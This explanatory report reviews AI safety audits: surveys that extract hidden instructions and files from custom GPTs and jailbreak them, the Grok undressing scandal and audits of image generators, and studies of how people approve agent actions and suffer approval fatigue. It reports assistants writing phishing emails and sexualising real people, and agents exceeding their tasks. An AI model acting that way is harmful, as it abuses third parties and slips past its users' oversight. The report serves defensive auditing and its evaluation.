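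Surveys test for leakage and misuse. In leakage, a stranger obtains the builder's instructions or files, which harms the builder. In misuse, the assistant does something the platform forbids, either because the builder designed it to or because a user got it to, and this usually harms someone other than the builder.

### An early survey

Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, tested 16 GPTs made by OpenAI and 200 third-party GPTs from an online repository. They asked each one for its instructions, with up to three attempts, and succeeded with 210 of the 216 (97.2%). The other six all lacked the code interpreter. They also got files out of all 24 GPTs they tested for file leakage.

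If a single attempt succeeds 70% of the time, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 97% of the time. A later survey with one attempt per assistant could therefore find a lower success rate even if nothing had improved.

Some of the leaked instructions told the assistant not to reveal them. To test such defences, four of the researchers attacked versions of OpenAI's image-making GPT that had a popular protective instruction, with ten attempts each. The paper reports that they always succeeded, but its results list three failures in 16 cases, all when extracting instructions from the version without the code interpreter. Removing a tool the assistant doesn't need seems to have helped more than telling it not to reveal its instructions.

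Yu and colleagues also found that direct requests to OpenAI's servers revealed the names and sizes of builders' files. They told OpenAI, which blocked those requests. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025) reports that the platform has also added access controls to the files, which explains why another team had little success downloading the originals. These controls don't necessarily stop an assistant from revealing a file's contents in its reply.

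### The largest survey and its denominator

Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, drew a 5% random sample of 16,717 GPTs from the 2024 crawl. Of these, 1,813 were no longer accessible, which left 14,904. They used a script to open assistants in a browser and send them seven standard attacks, then recorded each reply as vulnerable or not.

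The abstract describes an analysis of 14,904 GPTs, but the results by category add up to about 4,650. The researchers tested every GPT in seven named categories, such as Writing and Education. They tested 200 from each of the two remaining categories, "Other" and "None", which contain about 10,700 GPTs, or 71% of the sample, but supplied 9% of the tests. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) has since repeated the leak rate as a finding about all 14,904.

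This makes little difference for leakage, because the rate was close to 93% in both the named and the leftover categories. It matters more for social engineering, where the attack was a request for a message that would trick someone into giving up a password. The paper's overall rate is 80%, but the rates in the two leftover categories were 56% and 53.5%. Weighting each category by its size would give an overall rate of about 63%. That estimate is still rough, because the researchers picked half of those 400 GPTs for being the most popular and a quarter for being the least popular.

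Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that over 95% of custom GPTs lack adequate protection. Only 20 of the roughly 4,250 GPTs in the named categories resisted all seven attacks, and another 55 resisted six. But their yes-or-no grading counts a clumsy phishing email the same as working malicious code. The researchers also call their figures a lower bound for the whole store, which doesn't follow, since a sample can overstate a rate as easily as understate it.

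### From leaked instructions to harm

The harm to builders from a 93% leak rate depends on what their instructions contain. A stranger gains nothing by reading that a recipe assistant should be cheerful and use metric units. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* says that the value to an attacker is the privileged information in the prompt, and that the prompt may not contain any.

Yu and colleagues argue that leaking an assistant's instructions is harmful even if they contain no secrets, because writing them can take real creative work and a rival could use them to copy the assistant. This is a fair concern for someone who earns money from a popular GPT, but it hardly applies to a GPT that only its creator uses. Leaked instructions can also help people misuse the assistant, since someone who knows the exact rules can word a request to get around them.

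Files are more likely to hold something worth stealing, such as a paid course or a customer list. Researchers could test this by sorting the material they extract and reporting how many assistants leaked a password, personal data or unpublished work. That share would be a much better measure of harm than the leak rate. It would also help builders, who can avoid most of the danger by keeping secrets out of the assistant. Ogundoyin and colleagues recommend storing sensitive data on a separate server that the assistant can query.

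A leak can even be useful to users, who can't normally see whether a shopping assistant has instructions to favour one brand. Extracting those instructions is one of the few ways an outsider could find out.

### Breaking the store's rules

Some builders deliberately break the rules. OpenAI's early store policy banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship or performing regulated activities", as the Indian news site BOOM reported, but "girlfriend" bots appeared within hours of the store's launch. In March 2024, an incident database recorded GPTs that infringed copyright, promoted academic cheating or helped users evade safety limits (OECD's *OpenAI's GPT Store Flooded with Copyright-Infringing and Policy-Violating Chatbots* (2024)).

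*Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025) measured compliance more systematically, using an automated evaluation of 782 GPTs. According to Ogundoyin and colleagues' summary, more than half broke OpenAI's policies, and popular GPTs complied no better than others. The researchers examined only selected categories, so this share may not hold for the whole store. They reported the violating GPTs to OpenAI.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly OpenAI enforced its rules. Almost 11% of the GPTs in Ogundoyin's sample had disappeared before testing, and either OpenAI or their builders may have removed them. If OpenAI removed the worst ones, the survey would understate the problems users had encountered earlier.

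Ogundoyin and colleagues use "exploitable" and "malicious" interchangeably because criminals can use both kinds of GPT, but the difference matters. Someone who builds a gardening assistant that can be prompted to write a phishing email has broken no rule, and removing the assistant would protect nobody if ordinary ChatGPT would write the same email.

### Faults that come with the model

To find out whether it would, the researchers sent the same seven attacks to eight of OpenAI's unmodified models.

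| Attack | Custom GPTs that failed | Unmodified models that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Role play to get dangerous instructions | 96.5% | 4 of 8 |
| Request for the hidden instructions | 92.9% | 0 of 8 |
| Phishing email | 91.2% | 0 of 8 |
| Social-engineering message | 80.1% | 0 of 8 |
| Malicious code, requested as fiction | 69.5% | 2 of 8 |
| Reverse psychology | 51.4% | 4 of 8 |
| Persona that ignores all rules | 6.0% | 1 of 8 |

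Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that custom GPTs inherit some weaknesses from their base model and that customising a model can make others worse. Role-play attacks worked on GPT-4 and on nearly every custom GPT, which is consistent with inherited weakness.

None of the unmodified models wrote the phishing email, but 91% of the custom GPTs did, including 92% of those made for generating images. Thousands of builders working separately are unlikely to have introduced the same weakness, so it more probably comes from something the assistants share, such as the model version behind them or the way the platform combines the builder's instructions with its own. The leakage comparison is even less informative, because an unmodified model has no builder's instructions to reveal.

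Differences between assistants are better evidence of their builders' influence. The fictional request for malicious code worked on 88% of programming assistants and 39% of image generators, and the groups are too large for chance to explain the gap. But image generators may have declined because the request was off topic, so their lower rate doesn't prove that their builders made them safer.

The researchers also asked 135 assistants which model they used. Eleven wouldn't answer, and the others named GPT-4 or GPT-4-turbo, including both assistants that had resisted every attack and assistants that had failed every one. They infer that resistance depends on the builder. But models don't reliably report their own version, and a platform can replace the model under an existing assistant. In August 2026, for example, a builder complained on OpenAI's forum that a custom GPT had stopped reusing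 data from an outside service after GPT-5.6 rolled out (*Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026)).

A cleaner comparison would start with a custom GPT with no builder instructions, on the same platform. Testers would send it the attacks several times, add one builder's instructions and repeat the attacks the same day. They would attribute failures of the first version to the model or the platform, and any new failures to the builder. Since testers can extract the instructions from most assistants, they could run this test on copies of real ones, with the builders' permission.

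### Characters with borrowed identities

On Character.AI, the builder mainly supplies an identity, made up of a name, a description, a definition and a greeting, and the platform's model plays the character. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) puts the number of characters at more than 10 million, including public figures, therapists, trip planners and a piece of cheese.

Impersonation is hard to count in such a catalogue. A crawl could find every character named after a celebrity, but many users know they are playing a game. A character called a therapist is more worrying if it claims to hold a licence when a user sincerely asks. Testers could ask a random sample of these characters whether they are licensed and check whether the app displays anything that corrects the answer. They should use adult accounts as well as accounts registered to teenagers, because the same paper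 notes that young people can easily sign up with a false age.

The choice of characters can decide the result. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) collected 1,586 exchanges with two characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend. The researchers avoided characters with names like "Toxic Girlfriend" because these could inflate the rate of harm. That was reasonable for a comparison with Replika, but it leaves out characters whose builders made them cruel on purpose. A survey of what users encounter would have to include such characters in proportion to how often people talk to them.

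### Assistants that nobody uses

A store survey counts each assistant once, however often people use it. *Do No Harm?* (2026) examined 6,233 medical GPTs and found that 86% had been used in fewer than 100 conversations, while 15 had more than 100,000 interactions each. One builder had published 690 of the 6,233 GPTs, and if those share a template, testing all 690 would reveal little more than testing one.

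Suppose a store has 900 unsafe assistants with 50 conversations each and 100 safe ones with 10,000 each. Then 90% of the assistants are unsafe, but only about 4% of conversations involve one. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) comes closer to reflecting actual use by testing the top-ranked GPTs in each category, but it leaves out the rest of the store. Popular assistants are not necessarily safe, however. In Ogundoyin's survey, the failure rate for some attacks reached 99% in the most popular group, about the same as in the others.

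Crawls also miss private assistants, because these don't appear in a store. A company that builds an assistant for its staff and gives it internal documents has more to lose from a leak than most public builders. The public leak rate can't confidently be applied to such an assistant, because the company may have restricted its tools and who can use it.

### The end of custom GPTs

These rates describe a platform that OpenAI has decided to close. When OpenAI launched agents for workplace teams in April 2026, it called them an "evolution of GPTs" and kept existing GPTs for the time being (The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*). By August, people with personal accounts could no longer create or publish new GPTs. The standard retirement date for affected business workspaces is 11 December 2026, with approved extensions to February 2027 (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release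 notes*, 2026). The change affects all ChatGPT plans (OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*).

The replacement for GPTs is the plugin, which combines reusable instructions with files and connected apps. Builders can transfer a GPT's instructions and files, but OpenAI warns that the plugin may work differently, so an assistant needs testing again after the transfer, whether it passed or failed before. enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that builders can submit a plugin for review and publication in a directory, or share it directly as a ZIP file. A survey of the directory will miss plugins shared only as files. Anyone who receives one of those files may be able to open it and read the builder's instructions without attacking the assistant.

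## Test-account audits of image and video generators

Anyone with a photo of a colleague can upload it to an image generator and ask for a sexualised version, even if the colleague has never used the service. Researchers test whether generators comply by opening ordinary customer accounts, sending a fixed set of requests and recording what the service produces. When the company announces a fix, the researchers send the same requests again.

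The type of account matters more here than in a survey of chatbots, because companies often restrict image tools by age, country or subscription.

### The layers around a generator

Besides the model's trained refusals, an image generator can have the layers below. The last column shows where each layer usually exists, though this varies by company.

| Layer | Purpose | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
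| Prompt filter | Block forbidden requests before generation starts | App and API |
| Check of uploaded faces | Detect children or real people in a photo the user wants to edit | App, sometimes API |
| Consent system | Let people decide who may use their likeness | App only |
| Output classifier | Withhold a forbidden image or video after the model has made it | App and API |
| Watermark | Mark the result as AI-made, visibly or in hidden data | Hidden marks in both, visible labels often only in the app |
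| Account limits | Restrict features by age, country, subscription or number of images | App, while the API has separate limits for developers |

Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Marking an image as AI-generated does not prevent abuse, because a sexualised picture can humiliate a woman even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

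### Designing an audit

Testers can't use a stranger's photo, because a successful attack would produce the abuse they want to prevent. Instead, they use photos of themselves, consenting adults, or invented people. Invented faces are easy to obtain, but a filter for known people won't flag them. Photos of volunteers give a more realistic test of how the service treats private individuals.

Testers should send each request through every route and every kind of account the company offers. Because people can reasonably disagree about whether a picture is sexualised, two people then grade the results separately, ideally without knowing which account or date each came from. After a fix, the testers repeat the old requests and add new ones of the same kind to check whether the fix is general or blocks only the wording they reported.

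A company that recognised a tester's account could also treat it more strictly than a customer's. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, addresses this possibility in its *Transparency notice* (2023, updated August 2026), which provides for accounts "that are not attributable to Ofcom" where its research on platforms needs them.

### Grok's image editing on X

xAI's chatbot Grok has a public account on X, which made it an unusual image generator. A user could reply to a stranger's photo, ask the account to alter it and see the result appear in public. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from a European non-profit group, reports that 95% of the posts mentioning the account were replies to other people's posts. Most users didn't need a jailbreak, since simple, direct requests were enough.

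There were early signs of the scandal. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Grok was already producing sexually explicit images in response to requests on X in May 2025. In August, xAI added a mode for adult content to Grok's own website. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

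Requests for Grok to undress people increased during December, and on 31 December Elon Musk shared pictures that Grok had made. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk shared the pictures and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many.

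### Estimating the scale

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse, took a random sample. Conger and her co-authors analysed a much larger set, and AI Forensics began collecting images before the surge.

| Group | Images analysed | Dates | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
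| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to find sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. Applying their 41% estimate to 4.4 million posts gives 1.8 million images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classified 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised. From that sample, it estimated that about three million of 4.6 million images were sexualised.

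With a random sample that large, sampling error could change CCDH's total by only about 30,000 images either way. Its definition of a sexualized image affects the total far more, because it includes people in underwear or swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH also didn't consider the prompts used to make the images. The total therefore includes both altered photos of real people and pictures of people who don't exist, so it would be wrong to call all three million non-consensual.

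The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which corresponds to about 23,000 overall. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging age could widen it. The 23,000 figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, although Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's category also may not match the legal one.

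These percentages are shares of the images Grok posted, so they don't show how often it refused. This also makes the effect of a fix hard to measure. In AI Forensics' data, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. New safeguards may explain the fall, but free users had lost access by then, and public anger may have discouraged others. Sending the same requests before and after the safeguards were added would have shown whether the product itself had changed.

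### Restrictions that left other routes open

On 8 January (9 January by some accounts) X limited Grok's image creation to paying users. Verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and made virtually all of them afterwards. AI Forensics accuses X of making money from the restriction instead of removing the capability. Requiring payment may make abusers easier to trace, but it doesn't change what the generator will produce. A tester with a free account on X would have recorded the problem as fixed, even though a tester with a paid account might have seen no change.

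About five days later, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Newswav's *Elon Musk’s X restricts Grok photo editing* reported that the company also said it would "geoblock" such images in Grok on X where they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that the public account then ignored most such requests, although it still produced slightly less revealing versions. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app or website.

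A reporter from The Verge checked the other routes with photos of himself. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* summarises what he found.

| Route | Restriction announced by mid-January | Result of later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's public account on X | Paying users only, and no edits showing real people in revealing clothing | Mostly refused |
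| Grok's chat window on X | Blocked where such images are illegal | Produced intimate images of the reporter |
| Grok app | Not covered | Produced them without payment |
| Grok website | Not covered | Produced them without even an account |

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test by nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain. They gave the chatbot clothed photos of themselves and one another, said that the people shown had not consented, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. This came closer to a full audit than a test using one man's photos, which can't show how Grok treated women on the same routes.

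Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had warned that the subject was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all identical or nearly identical requests. The comparison suggests that refusing was technically feasible, but the reporters don't describe testing harmless edits, which would show whether the other three refuse too much.

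On 27 and 28 January Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%), a lower rate than in the first batch. Even if every request were independent, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. Some requests were follow-ups in the same conversation, so the evidence of improvement is even weaker. The second batch also had fewer requests, and xAI would not say whether it had changed anything between the two.

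Failed requests are harder to grade than successful ones. Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times across both batches, but it described the request as inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it gave no answer, displayed a generic error or showed a different, apparently invented person. Counting every missing image as a refusal would credit xAI for software faults. Graders need separate categories for a stated refusal, an error and an altered request.

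The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which US laws against AI-generated abuse might cover, so their rates apply to milder material. Wired had already reported that Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, was producing far more explicit content than the public account on X.

### The same gap in the law

Regulators faced a similar division between X and the other ways to use Grok. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, and on 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), X also had to submit a special risk report before deploying any Grok feature that would seriously change those risks. But AI Forensics notes that the DSA did not cover Grok's own website and mobile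 app, which were still producing the images.

Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January. Three weeks later, Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. When a chatbot creates images without searching the internet, the Online Safety Act generally covers them only if they are pornographic or users can share them with each other on the service. Ofcom was still considering a separate case about age checks. The UK's data-protection regulator could look more widely, and opened an investigation into both X and xAI over their use of personal data and Grok's safeguards.

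Other governments acted faster. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and authorities in France and California started investigations of their own.

Ofcom used its own accounts and devices to test X, and Grok on X, in February and March. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes one flaw found during the investigation, which sometimes let accounts without a verified adult age see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. Ofcom does not say whether the test accounts revealed the flaw. X changed the system, and on 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the related duties on reporting and complaints. Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision against X by then. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

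The Commission's case was also undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle criticised the risk assessments that X must file every year. None of X's three reports had assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The Commission has not yet ruled on that argument. The omission matters to red teams because a company that leaves a feature out of its risk assessment has less reason to test it.

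### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has also banned certain image generators directly. The ban is part of Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The AI Act regulates AI systems as products, so the ban can apply to a standalone app or website that falls outside the DSA.

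The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* lists three prohibited acts. Companies may not sell a system meant for creating nudified images or one that lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent them, and deployers may not use a system to create them. The law also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and Euronews (2026) reports that national authorities can remove unsafe products from the EU market.

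The requirement for reasonable safety measures makes test-account audits more useful as evidence. If one generator fulfills four in five abusive requests and its rivals refuse them all, its maker will struggle to argue that nothing better was possible. But "reasonable" does not specify an acceptable failure rate, and a maker could point to safeguards that an audit missed because it tested only one route.

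An audit of the major generators would also miss many of the services that people use for abuse. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images online at the time. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" sites, which put links to image-generation tools beside a politician's portrait or biography.

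Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. Someone who runs such a model at home can remove any filter that came with it, and has no account that a company could close.

### Systems that ask for consent

In Reuters' test, Grok had only the user's word about whether the person in a photo had consented, and it often complied even when the user said she hadn't. A consent system lets the person shown decide. OpenAI designed the likeness feature of its video app Sora this way, letting people add their own likeness and control who used it.

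Testing a system that lets people control who can make videos of them takes at least three accounts, one each for the person depicted, a friend who has her permission and a stranger who doesn't. The friend's request should work and the stranger's should fail. She then withdraws her permission, and the friend tries again. The testers also check what happens to videos the friend has already made, because withdrawing consent does little to protect her if he can keep publishing them.

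A consent system protects the likenesses that people have registered. It can't obtain permission from someone who has died or has never heard of the app, so the product needs another rule for them. Testers should also upload an ordinary photo of a volunteer who has not registered. If the app animates it, people who never joined have less protection than those who did. The same model may be available through an API, where the app's record of permissions might not apply.

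### Tests that the law forbids

Testers cannot check a generator's safeguards against child sexual abuse material by requesting it, because they could be committing a crime if the safeguards failed. Ofcom explains that nobody in the UK may possess intimate or sexual images of anyone under 18, including artificial ones. Since 6 February 2026, it has also been illegal there to create or request intimate images of an adult without consent, so UK testers need their subjects' permission for legal as well as ethical reasons.

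Auditors can instead measure parts of the problem separately. One test measures how reliably the service refuses to sexualise consenting adults. Another measures whether its age check recognises children in ordinary family photos, with no sexual request involved. With legal advice, a company's own engineers can run the prompt filter with the generator disconnected, so that no image can result.

Because the age check and the filter for sexual content were tested separately, estimating how often both fail requires a guess about how much their failures overlap. Suppose the age check misses 5% of children and the filter misses 10% of forbidden requests. If the two fail independently, both will fail in 0.5% of cases. If the same difficult photos defeat both, the figure could be as high as 5%.

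X's risk reports mention another safeguard, which compares images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. Testers can check this kind of matching with harmless files whose fingerprints they have added to the list. But a newly generated image has no fingerprint on the list, so a perfect score on this test would be weak evidence that a generator is safe.

Outsiders can also study what a service has already made public, as CCDH did. That work can expose them to illegal images, so they need a way to report what they find. When AI Forensics found images of people who appeared to be minors, it passed them to French regulators and Point de Contact, a French organisation that handles such reports.

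UK legislation on authorised testing instead lets approved bodies test for this material without breaking the law. Their results could replace the guesswork of separate tests, but other researchers couldn't lawfully repeat the work to check it.

### Refusing legitimate images

A generator can also be too strict. A filter that blocks all real faces would stop a cartoonist from mocking a minister, and one that blocks all nudity would stop a nurse from illustrating a breast examination or an art teacher from adapting a classical painting. A filter that blocks blood might stop a news organisation from reconstructing an attack.

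Public figures appeared in 6% of the images that AI Forensics collected. There were more than 350 of them, and a third were politicians. Some altered pictures of politicians are satire and others are sexual abuse, so a rule based only on the person's identity would either flag satire or miss abuse.

AI Forensics also argues that the law should cover more than sexually explicit images, because removing a Muslim woman's hijab in a photo can violate her dignity without showing nudity. A filter based on this broader definition would have to account for what a picture means to the person in it, and would probably block more harmless edits.

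An audit can measure these mistakes by pairing each forbidden request with a legitimate one. For example, a volunteer might upload her photo and ask to see herself in a swimsuit she is thinking of buying. A second tester, posing as a stranger, would then upload the same photo and ask for the same edit. If the two edited images are identical, an output classifier that sees only the image can't allow one and block the other.

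## Studies of how people approve an agent's actions

An agent that can buy a ticket, delete a file or send an email can do damage that its user can't undo. Many products therefore show an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm an action before the agent carries it out. Google added these prompts to Gemini after the calendar attacks. Testing the model alone can't measure how well they work, because the safeguard depends on both the prompt and how the person responds to it.

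### What a prompt asks and shows

Products differ in which actions they ask the user to approve. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* that OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks before it places an order or sends an email. Claude Code's original default was stricter, asking before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

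Most approval prompts give the user little information about the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that they typically show a raw command on a single line, while some products just ask whether to allow the action. A short command can hide much of what the agent will do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. A prompt can also misdescribe the action, so even a careful reader may approve the wrong thing.

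Users can usually allow an action once, refuse it, or tell the product not to ask again about actions of that kind. They can often turn the prompts off entirely. Claude Code offers a bypass mode that skips prompts, a sandbox (a closed workspace that limits what commands can access), and an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews risky actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode by default. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they have little control over.

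### A measure with two factors

The protection that prompts give is the share of harmful actions they stop:

protection = P(prompt, if the action is harmful) × P(rejection, if prompted)

Suppose an agent asks for approval before 80% of harmful actions, and users reject 30% of those requests. Then the prompts stop 24% of harmful actions (0.8 × 0.3). Another 20% go ahead without a prompt, and 56% go ahead with the user's approval.

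The company could make the agent ask about every action, which would raise the first factor to 1. If people still rejected 30% of the harmful actions, protection would rise to 30%. But most of the extra prompts would concern harmless actions, and people who approve one harmless action after another may stop reading. If the rejection rate fell to 20%, protection would be 20%, lower than before. In this example, asking about every action helps only if the rejection rate stays above 24%.

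Psychologists use the term habituation for this weakening response to a repeated signal. It was a concern in computer security long before AI agents. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites older research in which people overlooked or misunderstood the permissions that Android apps requested, and in which repeated privacy notices added up to a substantial burden. Researchers usually call the problem approval fatigue when it involves agents.

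The measure doesn't cover every way people control an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers also set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it run and review the result. The measure also doesn't count harmless actions that people wrongly reject, so testers have to report those separately.

### How often people approve

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude presented for approval.

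Many Claude Code users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without approval. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which in practice allows almost anything. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, and that people give it more autonomy as they gain experience.

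People can approve 97% of an agent's prompts and still be reviewing them carefully. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns a harmful action, a perfect reviewer could approve 99.9% of the prompts. Usage data therefore can't show how often people approve harmful actions. Measuring that requires prompts for actions that researchers already know are harmful.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) has better evidence of change over time, from people who review code written by agents. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's work and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of another agent, Devin. The reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which the paper interprets as a sign of habituation. Better code would need fewer comments, though, so some of the change may reflect justified trust.

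*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). Because the sample contains only failures, it doesn't show how often either problem leads to mishandled files.

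### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic measured the second factor directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that Anthropic was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was interested in. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which the computer would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

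The decline fits approval fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest. They may have taken less care than customers would, because a mistake in the test environment couldn't make them lose their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Even so, the sample is large, and the rejection rate is so low that customers could reject three times as many dangerous commands and still approve more than half.

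Seeing an agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise a coding agent. Some of its programs contained a hidden fault that the automatic checks missed, and others failed the checks openly. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults. They fixed 12 of 24 when the hidden fault came straight after an open failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Only six people contributed to the last figure and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

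### An assistant that does too much

Yan studied people from outside the software industry, who more closely resemble a consumer agent's customers. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

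One group had to approve or reject every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and asked about the rest. Members of the third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. The table shows what happened to the excess actions.

| Design | Led to a prompt | Rejected, if prompted | Blocked without a prompt | Blocked in total |
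|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 100% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Automated review first | 100% | 54% | 0% | 54% |
| Users' own rules | 81% | 33% | 13% | 40% |

In the third group, prompts stopped 27% of the excess actions (0.81 × 0.33), and "never" rules stopped another 13%. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was ready to act. They then approved two thirds of the excess actions it asked about.

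The first group saw the most prompts and also rejected the largest share, but 18 prompts in a study of about 11 minutes are too few to count as evidence against approval fatigue. Some of the strictest people in the third group had also chosen "never" for some actions, so the assistant blocked those actions without prompting them. This explains only part of the gap in rejection rates between the two groups, because the third group still blocked less in total.

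Some approvals were reasonable. In the third group, 31 people were asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them agreed. Many customers would welcome that call. Excluding that request, people in the third group still approved 61% of the excess actions they were asked about, compared with 32% in the first group. Nobody's own money or messages were at stake, so the rates could differ in real use.

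### Attention beyond the prompt

Tang and colleagues tested whether supervising an agent helps people avoid dark patterns, interface designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. The 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and eight while watching recordings of Operator. They could skip a recording to show they disagreed with the agent.

Participants nearly always examined an action when Operator asked for confirmation, but otherwise tended to accept its choices. They avoided 10 of the 16 kinds of dark pattern more often when supervising Operator than when working alone, four equally often (which the paper counts as improvements) and two less often. However, they noticed fewer manipulations, because they concentrated on the item or browser tab that Operator had chosen. The individual rates are rough because so few people did each task, but they suggest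 that asking people to confirm the final purchase can't make up for a misleading page several steps earlier.

### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to ask users for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. If the eliminated prompts were for harmless actions, users lose no protection and may read the remaining ones more carefully. But the figure doesn't measure how much harm was prevented, and many tasks need access to something outside the sandbox.

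Better-timed approval requests can also reduce the burden on users. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants finished tasks 13.5% faster when they could confirm intermediate steps, and 81% preferred this arrangement. These results don't show that people would stop more attacks. Users could also approve a plan instead of each step, but the agent may change course after reading a malicious web page. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends keeping the agreed limits in place when that happens.

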